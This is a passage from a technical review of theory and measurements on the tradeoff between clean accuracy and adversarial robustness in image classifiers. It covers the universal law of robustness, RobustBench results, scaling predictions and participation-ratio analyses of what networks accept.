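The size of a network matters in another way when some labels are partly random. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, conjectured that a small network can fit such data only if its output changes steeply somewhere. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved a version for almost any kind of model in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*. They measure steepness by the Lipschitz constant, the fastest rate at which the output changes per unit of ℓ2 distance. With n training points, N numbers per input and p parameters, it must be at least about

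√(nN/p)

up to logarithmic factors and a factor for how closely the model fits the noise. The inputs have a length of about 1 and must satisfy isoperimetry, a form of concentration of measure, or be a mixture of distributions that do. The parameters must not be extremely large.

The idea of the proof is easiest to follow when the labels are coin flips, +1 or −1:

1. Take one function with Lipschitz constant L. The inputs where it equals +1 lie at least 2/L from the inputs where it equals −1. By concentration of measure, one of these two sets has a probability of at most about e^(−N/L²).
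2. To match all n labels, a sizeable share of the training points must land in that rare set. The chance of this is at most about e^(−nN/L²).
3. A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions. The chance that any of them fits is at most about e^(p − nN/L²), which is tiny unless L is at least about √(nN/p).

A smooth fit, with L near 1, therefore takes about nN parameters. For MNIST's 60,000 images of 784 pixels, that is 47 million. A model with only 60,000 parameters would have an L of about 28. That 28 is √N, the same factor by which Gao and colleagues' networks fall short of the minimum-distance classifier, but here it comes from having too few parameters. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) proves the same rate for models with any number of outputs, if L combines the sensitivities of all of them.

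About nN parameters are also enough. Bubeck and Sellke show this by placing a smooth bump at each training point, with its height equal to the point's label. Each bump takes N + 1 numbers, N for its location and one for its height.

In practice, a robust MNIST classifier can have far fewer than 47 million parameters. Bubeck and Sellke cite experiments by Mądry and colleagues in which robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to about 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. They suggest that the relevant dimension is between 15 and 150, because digits vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels, which lowers the prediction to between 1 and 10 million parameters. The same reasoning gives 10 to 100 billion for ImageNet. They describe these estimates as highly speculative.

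Peter's explicit constants show how little the theorem proves at this scale. His lower bound is at most

(τ/512) · √(nN/p)

where τ is how far the training error falls below the noise level, and is at most 1. With one parameter per MNIST image, the bound is below 0.06. Any function that equals +1 at one point of a unit sphere and −1 at another already has a Lipschitz constant of at least 1. The constants are not optimised, but with them, a model with one parameter per image is constrained only if the images have more than about 260,000 values.

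The law applies only to a model that has memorised part of the noise in its training labels, and Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training early could avoid this. For such a model, the law constrains the Lipschitz constant and does not directly limit clean or robust accuracy. The Lipschitz constant describes the function only where it is steepest, which may affect almost no new inputs. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit the data even when its average squared gradient is exponentially small.

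von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) replace the steepest place with an average in *The Price of Robustness*. They measure robustness by the average distance from an input to the decision boundary, which, unlike the Lipschitz constant of a score, does not depend on the scale of the scores. If a classifier's training error is clearly below the lowest true error possible for its class of models, this distance is at most of order √(p/(nN)). Here p is the logarithm of the number of classifiers in the class, which grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. With p close to n, the average distance is of order 1/√N, and keeping it constant again takes about nN parameters. The result still depends on fitting noise, but it applies to classifiers themselves.

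The original conjecture is that a two-layer network with m neurons needs an L of at least about √(n/m), however large its weights are. Bubeck and Sellke did not settle it because their proof requires bounded parameters, and they found three-layer networks with huge weights that violate the law. Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proved the conjecture up to one logarithmic factor for ReLU and every other activation made of straight pieces. A two-layer ReLU network bends along flat surfaces, one for each neuron. Bends on different surfaces cannot cancel, so a network with Lipschitz constant L cannot change slope by more than 2L at any of them. Any such network therefore has an equivalent with bounded weights, however large the original weights are. It is still unknown whether the logarithmic factor is necessary, and the conjecture remains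 open for general activations at most widths.

### Networks of a fixed size

Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021) make a stronger claim in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*. They argue that training a network of fixed size inevitably makes it either inaccurate or unstable, even where an accurate and stable network of another size exists. Their theorem covers certain two-class tasks and ReLU networks of any chosen size. If there is enough data, then with high probability:

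- some network of that size labels every training and validation point correctly;
- for every network of that size, a single tiny perturbation of at most two input numbers causes errors on at least q of those points;
- a network of another size is correct on all the points and in a small region around each.

The second statement holds for any training method, including adversarial training. But q can be a very small share of the data. The theorem requires the number of data points to be at least a constant times (q × W)^(3/2), where W is the product of the layer widths after adding one to each. If the constant is 1, the theorem guarantees that a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons fails on at least 15 of 60,000 data points. With ten times as much data, that minimum rises to 70, so the guaranteed share of failures falls by about half. The theorem is therefore compatible with a robust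 accuracy close to 100%.

The classes in these tasks also come extremely close together. The theorem guarantees stability for the network of another size only up to a radius that shrinks in proportion to one over the fourth power of the number of training points. With 60,000 training points and a constant of 1, that radius is below 10⁻¹⁹. CIFAR-10 images from different classes differ by at least 0.2 in some pixel, so the example has little relevance to photographs.

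### Learning in a reasonable time

Finding a robust classifier may take too long even with enough data and a large enough model. Nakkiran cites a task constructed by Bubeck, Lee, Price and Razenshteyn in which a robust classifier exists but, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn it. Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan showed in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) that the prospects for efficient learning are better when the inputs are Gaussian.

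How winding a decision boundary is can be described by a number K such that, for every distance r, at most a share Kr of inputs lie within an ℓ2 distance r of the boundary. For a flat boundary, K can be 1. Given K, r and a tolerance τ, an algorithm can find a classifier whose clean error is at most τ higher than that of the best classifier with the same K. For the classifier it finds, the share of inputs within r of the boundary is at most a constant times Kr.

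An older method fits a polynomial to the labels and classifies inputs by its sign, but the boundary can wind so much that a small perturbation changes many labels. Lange and colleagues give the polynomial Q another input, a, which represents distance. They require Q(x, a) to increase with a at least as fast as it changes with x. Q(x, r) and Q(x, −r) are then upper and lower bounds on Q(x′, 0) for every x′ within r of x. The algorithm keeps the average gap between these bounds narrow and picks a random threshold between 0 and 1. An attacker can change the label only if the threshold falls inside the gap. The full algorithm enforces the requirement only on average and smooths the polynomial to handle exceptions.

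When Kr is no larger than about τ, the running time is roughly N^(K²/τ²). This nearly matches a known lower bound for a broad family of algorithms that are not required to be robust, so requiring robustness adds almost nothing to the running time. The running time is still far from practical. With 784 inputs, K = 1 and τ = 0.1, the formula gives about 10²⁸⁹ steps, ignoring constants and logarithms.

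The guarantee is also relative to the best classifier for a given K. If the Bayes classifier has a more winding boundary, its clean error may be lower than that of any classifier for that K, and the algorithm does not remove this difference.

### How far a robust boundary moves

Two papers from late 2026 measure the gap between robust classifiers and the Bayes classifier. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (October 2026) studies the two-class classifier with the best possible robust accuracy under a perturbation budget of ε. Within any bounded region, its boundary lies at most a constant times ε from the Bayes boundary if the Bayes boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε if it has corners. This holds for any norm, provided the evidence for one class over the other grows at least in proportion to the distance from the Bayes boundary.

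In the class-imbalance example of Dobriban and colleagues, the decision boundary moves smoothly as the perturbation budget grows. With ‖μ‖ = 1 and a rare class that makes up 20% of the data, a budget of 0.01 moves the boundary by 0.007 and a budget of 0.1 moves it by 0.077. The larger move lowers clean accuracy by only about 0.04 percentage points, because inputs near the Bayes boundary are almost equally likely to belong to either class.

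At a corner, the robust classifier can cut off the tip to shorten its boundary. Cutting off a tip of size s removes a strip of vulnerable inputs with an area of about sε. It also mislabels an area of about s², where the class probabilities differ by about s, so it lowers clean accuracy by about s³. Cutting is worthwhile until s³ equals sε, which happens at s = √ε.

These rates are the best possible, but the constants depend on the data and typically grow with the number of dimensions. Reaching the rates from examples alone is infeasible for images, because the proof requires about ε^(−CN) examples, with C between 1.5 and 3. With only N = 14 dimensions, a budget of ε = 0.1 and C = 2, that is 10²⁸ examples. A boundary close to the Bayes boundary does not guarantee high robust accuracy either, because many inputs may lie near both.

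In November, Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026) studied the worst case over a whole family of distributions in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*. They found a range of attack radii for which no learning method can achieve both the best possible rate on clean inputs and the best possible rate under attack. In their one-dimensional example, the attack radius is n^(−1/2) for n training examples. The table shows how the worst-case errors, in excess of the Bayes classifier's clean error, shrink with n:

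| Method | Excess error under attack |
|---|---|
| Best under attack, with no limit on clean error | n^(−3/8) |
| Best under attack, with clean excess error kept at its optimal rate of n^(−1/2) | n^(−1/3) |

Accuracy and robustness conflict when the more likely label switches and then switches back within a narrow interval. A classifier can ignore the interval, which lowers its clean accuracy, or change its prediction there, which exposes inputs near the interval's edges to attack. If the probability of a label changes at a steady rate, ignoring an interval of width h lowers accuracy by about h², and following it lowers accuracy under attack by about r, the attack radius. For h = 0.1 and r = 0.05, these reductions are about 0.01 and 0.05, so ignoring the interval is more robust, but the Bayes classifier follows it.

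The penalty in the example is mild. The two errors under attack differ by a factor of n^(1/24), which is about 1.8 for a million examples if one ignores constants. The result does not contradict the October bounds. If the evidence grows in proportion to the distance from a smooth boundary, as in the October paper, the distribution falls just outside the range of Zhang and colleagues' tradeoff theorem, which requires more inputs whose labels are close to a coin flip.

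Rates of this kind are of little use for images. With 784 dimensions and the same smoothness, the optimal clean rate is about n^(−0.002), so 60,000 examples would reduce the worst-case error by only about 2%.

### Data with few underlying dimensions

Images would be easier to learn if they varied in only a few ways. Javanmard and Mehrabi (2022), in *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, cite estimates of about 14 underlying dimensions for MNIST and 35 for CIFAR-10. They model each input as x = φ(Wz), where z is a list of k hidden numbers, W is a matrix that turns them into N numbers, and φ is an increasing function applied to each of those N numbers. The label depends only on z, but the attacker perturbs x.

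The tradeoff provably disappears in the limit if the smallest singular value of W grows fast enough with N. How fast depends on the budget and the norm. Under this condition, the Bayes classifier also has the lowest possible error under attack. To see why, suppose there is no φ and W has independent standard normal entries, with N = 784 and k = 14. The smallest singular value of W is about 24, so a perturbation of ℓ2 length 1 moves the recovered hidden numbers by at most about 0.04.

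This robust classifier reduces 784 numbers to 14 and then to one label, but the directions it discards contain no information about the label. Part of the benefit comes from the model itself, because the large singular values that weaken the attack also push the classes further apart, which makes a fixed budget small compared with the distance between them. Low dimension does not make every classifier robust. Javanmard and Mehrabi construct one whose error under attack stays above its clean error by a constant amount, however large N is.

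### What each theorem calls accuracy

These results use "accuracy" for different quantities, and several of them are not clean accuracy on new inputs.

| Source | Accuracy | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Correct labels for all valid inputs | The same labels under every perturbation shorter than r |
| *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* | Clean accuracy on new inputs | Robust accuracy |
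| Nakkiran | Clean accuracy on new inputs | Robust accuracy under an ℓ∞ budget |
| Bubeck and Sellke, Shmalo, Peter | Average squared error on training data, below the noise level | Lipschitz constant |
| von Berg and colleagues | Share of training labels wrong, below the lowest true error in the class | Average ℓ2 distance to the decision boundary |
| Bastounis and colleagues | Exact agreement with the true labels on training and validation points | Agreement with the true labels after a tiny perturbation |
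| Lange and colleagues | Clean error on new inputs, compared with the best classifier for a given K | Share of inputs within r of the boundary |
| *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* | Greatest distance between the robust and Bayes boundaries in a bounded region | The budget ε for which the classifier is optimal |
| Zhang and colleagues | Clean error above that of the Bayes classifier, in the worst case over a family of distributions | Error under attack above the Bayes classifier's clean error, in the same worst case |
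| Javanmard and Mehrabi | Clean error on new inputs, compared with the lowest possible | Error under attack, compared with the lowest possible |

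## What measurements on image classifiers show

None of these theorems gives a usable figure for the size of the tradeoff on photographs, so it has to be measured. The evidence comes from networks trained to resist attack and from standard networks, which are trained without regard to robustness.

### How a robust accuracy is obtained

Most published figures come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with AutoAttack. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) lists the four attacks that make up AutoAttack. Two are forms of projected gradient descent, one of which targets particular wrong labels. The third searches for the smallest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth tries random changes to square patches of the image, using only the network's outputs. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks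 fail.

On ImageNet the ℓ∞ budget is 4/255, half the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

Like any attack, AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, but weaker attacks give a looser one. TRADES had a robust accuracy of about 57% in its original evaluation, but 53.08% on the leaderboard of late 2020. Four other published defences on that leaderboard scored 1.35% or less. If a paper reports a lower figure for its own model than AutoAttack finds, RobustBench shows the paper's figure. RobustBench also restricts which models can enter, because a fixed set of attacks is unreliable against some defences, such as those that randomise their outputs.

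### The best figures

In late 2020, the most robust CIFAR-10 network on the leaderboard had 91.10% clean accuracy and 65.87% robust accuracy, while a standard network had 94.78% and zero. Bunzel (2026) reports in *VanillaBench* that the top robust accuracy had risen to 75.28% by July 2026, and that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. Two papers report strong results from models that are not among the leaders Bunzel describes. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, trained a vision transformer on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues trained AdvXL, a vision transformer with a billion parameters, on more than a billion web images and tested it on ImageNet.

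| Data set and ℓ∞ budget | Network | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best standard network | 99.50% | Not reported |
| | RobustBench leader | 93.60% | 75.28% |
| | Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Best standard network | 91.00% | Not reported |
| | RobustBench leader | 78.80% | 62.12% |
| | AdvXL | 83.9% | 71.0% |

Both RobustBench leaders use MeanSparse, a 2024 method that edits a network after training by removing small deviations of its internal features from their average. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes a network trained to 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. The CIFAR-10 leader has the same design, but its robust accuracy is 1.6 points higher with almost the same clean accuracy, so discarding some information seems to have helped.

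### Has the gap in clean accuracy narrowed?

Bunzel compared 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench with standard ones. For each year, the table shows the average clean accuracy of the robust models published that year and how far it fell below that of the best standard network up to then.

| Year | CIFAR-10, robust models | Shortfall | ImageNet, robust models | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
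| 2019 | 87.0% | 12.4 points | 62.6% | 25.0 points |
| 2020 | 84.6% | 14.9 points | 60.3% | 30.0 points |
| 2022 | 87.5% | 12.0 points | 72.6% | 18.4 points |
| 2023 | 93.2% | 6.3 points | 75.9% | 15.1 points |
| 2024 | 91.4% | 8.1 points | 77.4% | 13.7 points |

The shortfall has roughly halved since 2020, but these figures don't isolate how much accuracy is lost to robustness. The best standard ImageNet network, CoCa, is a large model trained on images and text, while 29 of the 30 robust ImageNet models used no data beyond ImageNet. Robust models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet than standard networks of the same or a similar design. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10, the average shortfall was 17.5 points. These comparisons are also uneven, because some robust CIFAR models trained on extra images that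 their standard counterparts did not use.

Experiments that change the training of robust networks are more informative. The robust accuracies in the next table were measured under different attacks, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

| Change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10: from original images only to 90% synthetic images | 77.2% → 94.4% | 56.9% → 73.8% |
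| CIFAR-10: larger network, five times as many training epochs | 94.4% → 95.8% | 71.3% → 75.0% |
| ImageNet: larger network, longer training, a billion more images | 73.4% → 83.3% | 53.0% → 68.2% |
| ImageNet: three attack steps instead of one in final training | 75.0% → 73.0% | 50.6% → 52.5% |

The first two rows are from Wu and colleagues, whose synthetic images came from a diffusion model, and the last two are from Wang and colleagues. More data, larger networks and longer training raised both clean and robust accuracy. The last row shows a tradeoff. With the same network size and data, a stronger training attack raised robust accuracy by 1.9 points but lowered clean accuracy by 2.0 points.

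Adversarial training can lower clean accuracy without improving robustness. Wu and colleagues varied β, the weight that TRADES puts on resisting attacks. Raising β from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 93.1% and robust accuracy slightly, from 71.2% to 70.7%. Robust accuracy was highest, at 71.3%, when β was 3.

A large part of the accuracy loss in earlier robust networks was therefore avoidable, as Raghunathan and colleagues' account of too few training examples would predict. The rest of the loss may remain even with enough data, because a standard network given the same images and computing power would probably improve too. Settling this would require training matched pairs of networks, one with attacks and one without, at several scales.

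*Double Visual Defense* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) came fairly close to such a comparison. It used CLIP, a kind of model that learns to match images with captions and can then classify an image by comparing it with class names. The paper's version, ΔCLIP, was trained on attacked images from the start. On ImageNet, it had 74.8% clean accuracy and 60.0% robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255, compared with 76.6% and zero for OpenAI's CLIP. The 1.8-point difference in clean accuracy is small, but ΔCLIP is a larger network and learned from more images with better captions. On a set of photographs chosen to be difficult, ΔCLIP was 31 points behind OpenAI's CLIP.

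OpenAI's model was trained on 400 million captioned images, so a large data set without adversarial training evidently gives no protection against these attacks. More data does not reliably protect networks from ordinary corruptions such as blur and noise either. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), one large network trained on 142 million images failed on 9.6% of corrupted ImageNet pictures, while a smaller one trained on 22 billion failed on 37.5%.

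### A predicted ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far scaling could go. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images, and fitted the loss with a formula of the form

loss = A/P^a + B/n^b + E

where P is the number of parameters and n the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the data grow, and E is what remains. B and E also depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones. Even with perfect synthetic images, the fit predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Getting there would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of 2024. Their own best network took a little over 10²¹, so the prediction extends the trend by nearly nine orders of magnitude. It also assumes no better training method. The gain of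 only 1.6 points since then is at least consistent with slow progress.

Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong to find out why there might be a ceiling. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled these images. If people would label the other 7,371 correctly, average human accuracy on the whole attacked set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because they no longer clearly showed the original class. For about 39% of those, most of the human labellers gave the same wrong answer as the network. Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy would be 79.49%.

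The close agreement between the two figures of 90% may be partly a coincidence. The three people also mislabelled more than a tenth of the 2,629 images in their clean versions, so the attack did not cause all their errors. No one designed perturbations to fool the people themselves, and doing so could lower human accuracy further.

The invalid images show that a perturbation within the 8/255 budget can change what a small colour photograph depicts when the attack targets a robust network, even though Yang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 images of different classes are much further apart than the budget. Benchmarks may therefore penalise a network for giving the label that people would give, but only on about 7% of the test set, which is far too little to explain why standard networks score zero.

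### Which inputs does a network accept?

Robust accuracy concerns inputs close to test images. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, instead study all the inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class. They define the network's perceptual manifold for, say, "cat" as every possible image to which it gives a cat probability above 0.9. They sample this set as follows:

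1. Start with an image of pure noise, in which every colour value is a random number between 0 and 1.
2. Change the image in the direction that raises the log-probability of "cat" fastest, and reset any value that leaves the range from 0 to 1.
3. Repeat until the probability passes 0.9, and keep the resulting image.

They then measure how many directions the samples spread in. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances of the samples along perpendicular directions (the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix), the participation ratio is

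(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Ten equal variances give a ratio of 10. If one variance is 9 and the other nine are 1, the ratio is only 3.6, because half the total variance is in one direction. A second estimate of dimension compares the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours. These two distances become more similar as the dimension rises.

For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a class. The neighbour method gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. On ImageNet, a standard network's participation ratio exceeded 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, while the ratio for photographs was about 20.

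Salvatore and colleagues argue that a set with so many dimensions fills most of image space, so every image lies close to it and a small perturbation can reach it. They illustrate this with a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in a D-dimensional cube with sides of 1. The average squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The 6 appears because two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by 1/6 in mean square. The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent, and the second covers any remaining distance in the other directions.

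In a space of D = 3,072 dimensions, the squared distance from a random point to a low-dimensional ellipsoid is about 500, nearly as large as the squared distance to a second random point. In the simulation, which used radii between 6 and 30, the squared distance fell to about 50 when the ellipsoid had all 3,072 dimensions. The formula gives about 11 in that case because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere.

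The fall depends on the radii as well as the dimension. A ball of radius 1 has all 3,072 dimensions and the highest possible participation ratio, but its squared distance from a random point is about 468. The participation ratio stays the same when a set is scaled up or down, so it is not enough to determine how close the set is to a random point.

### CLIP and the 18 networks

For CLIP, Salvatore and colleagues replaced the probability with the cosine similarity between an image and a text, and required it to be at least 0.6. When they started from CIFAR-10-sized images, the participation ratio was 2,650 for "a photo of a cat" and 2,652 for "a photo of a truck". At CLIP's full input size, it was above 135,000 for descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom" and just as high for a string of random letters.

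They take this as evidence that the inputs CLIP accepts fill image space regardless of the text. But the control also suggests that the ratio measures little of what CLIP has learned about bedrooms. Real photographs typically score only about 0.3 against simple descriptions, so a threshold of 0.6 excludes most real pictures of the thing described.

They also tested two predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks. The first was that more robust networks would have lower participation ratios, and they did, down to about 250 for the most robust. The second was that random noise would be farther from the accepted set in networks with lower ratios. The squared distance rose from near zero for the highest ratios to about 600 for the lowest. Robust ImageNet networks showed the same pattern.

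Samples from standard networks looked like noise, but a network with 71% robust accuracy produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer, for which its ratios were between 80 and 140. That network apparently became confident only when an image had some of the visible structure that people use. However, a robust network does not necessarily sort images as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) draws this conclusion from tests of 21 adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers.

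### What the participation ratio measures

Strictly speaking, the accepted set has the same dimension for every network, robust or fragile. A network's probabilities change continuously with its input, so if an image has a cat probability of 0.95, all sufficiently similar images stay above 0.9. The set therefore contains a small ball around each of its points, which gives it all 3,072 dimensions. The images that people call cats probably also form a full-dimensional set, because a cat photograph with a little noise in any direction still shows a cat. The comparison of 3,060 with 10 is between everything a network accepts and a collection of clean photographs, which is much narrower than everything a person would accept.

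The participation ratio describes how the sampled points spread, which depends on where the sampling starts. In a fragile network, a slight change to random noise is enough to reach 90% confidence, so the samples are nearly the same as the noise and have its ratio of almost 3,072. If the search for cats began with photographs of dogs, the samples would be slightly changed dog photographs and their ratio would be close to 10, even though the network and the accepted set would be the same.

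The two confirmed predictions are therefore not independent. If the search has to move the noise a long way, mostly in a few directions, the samples vary more in those directions and the ratio falls. For example, adding variation with a variance of 30 in each of ten directions lowers the ratio of uniform noise from 3,072 to about 34, even though the noise in all the other directions remains. Salvatore and colleagues repeated the distance measurement starting from photographs, and the distances were slightly shorter but closely tracked those from noise. The link between robustness and distance therefore does not depend on starting from noise.

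The fixed threshold also affects the comparison. Robust networks typically assign a probability of only 60% to 70% to the correct label on test images they classify correctly, while standard networks often assign 95% or more. With a threshold of 0.9, the search must therefore find images to which a robust network assigns a higher probability than it does to most real examples, so it has to go further. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a positive constant would change these probabilities, and therefore which images pass the threshold, without changing any label or the network's robust accuracy.

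The sampling was harder for robust networks, where it more often needed added noise or momentum. It failed altogether for dogs in one robust network and for horses in another.

A robust classifier can have a high-dimensional accepted set, contrary to what Salvatore and colleagues conclude. When the valid examples are at μ and −μ, the most robust classifier uses only the component along μ, and it confidently accepts for one class every input beyond a flat boundary. Pushing random points straight towards that boundary doesn't change their variation in any other direction, so in 784 dimensions the participation ratio would be about 783. One of the 18 networks also had a high ratio despite substantial robustness. Its robust accuracy was 43%, and its ratio for frogs was 3,016, hardly below that of a standard network.

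Results for photographs may still differ from those in this example. Adversarial training could lower the ratio and raise robust accuracy through separate mechanisms, and the correlation across networks cannot rule that out. Gao and colleagues' alignment measurements had a similar limit, since they could not establish what made the networks fragile. A direct test would train networks for a lower participation ratio without exposing them to attacks, then measure their robust accuracy. None of the 18 networks was trained this way.
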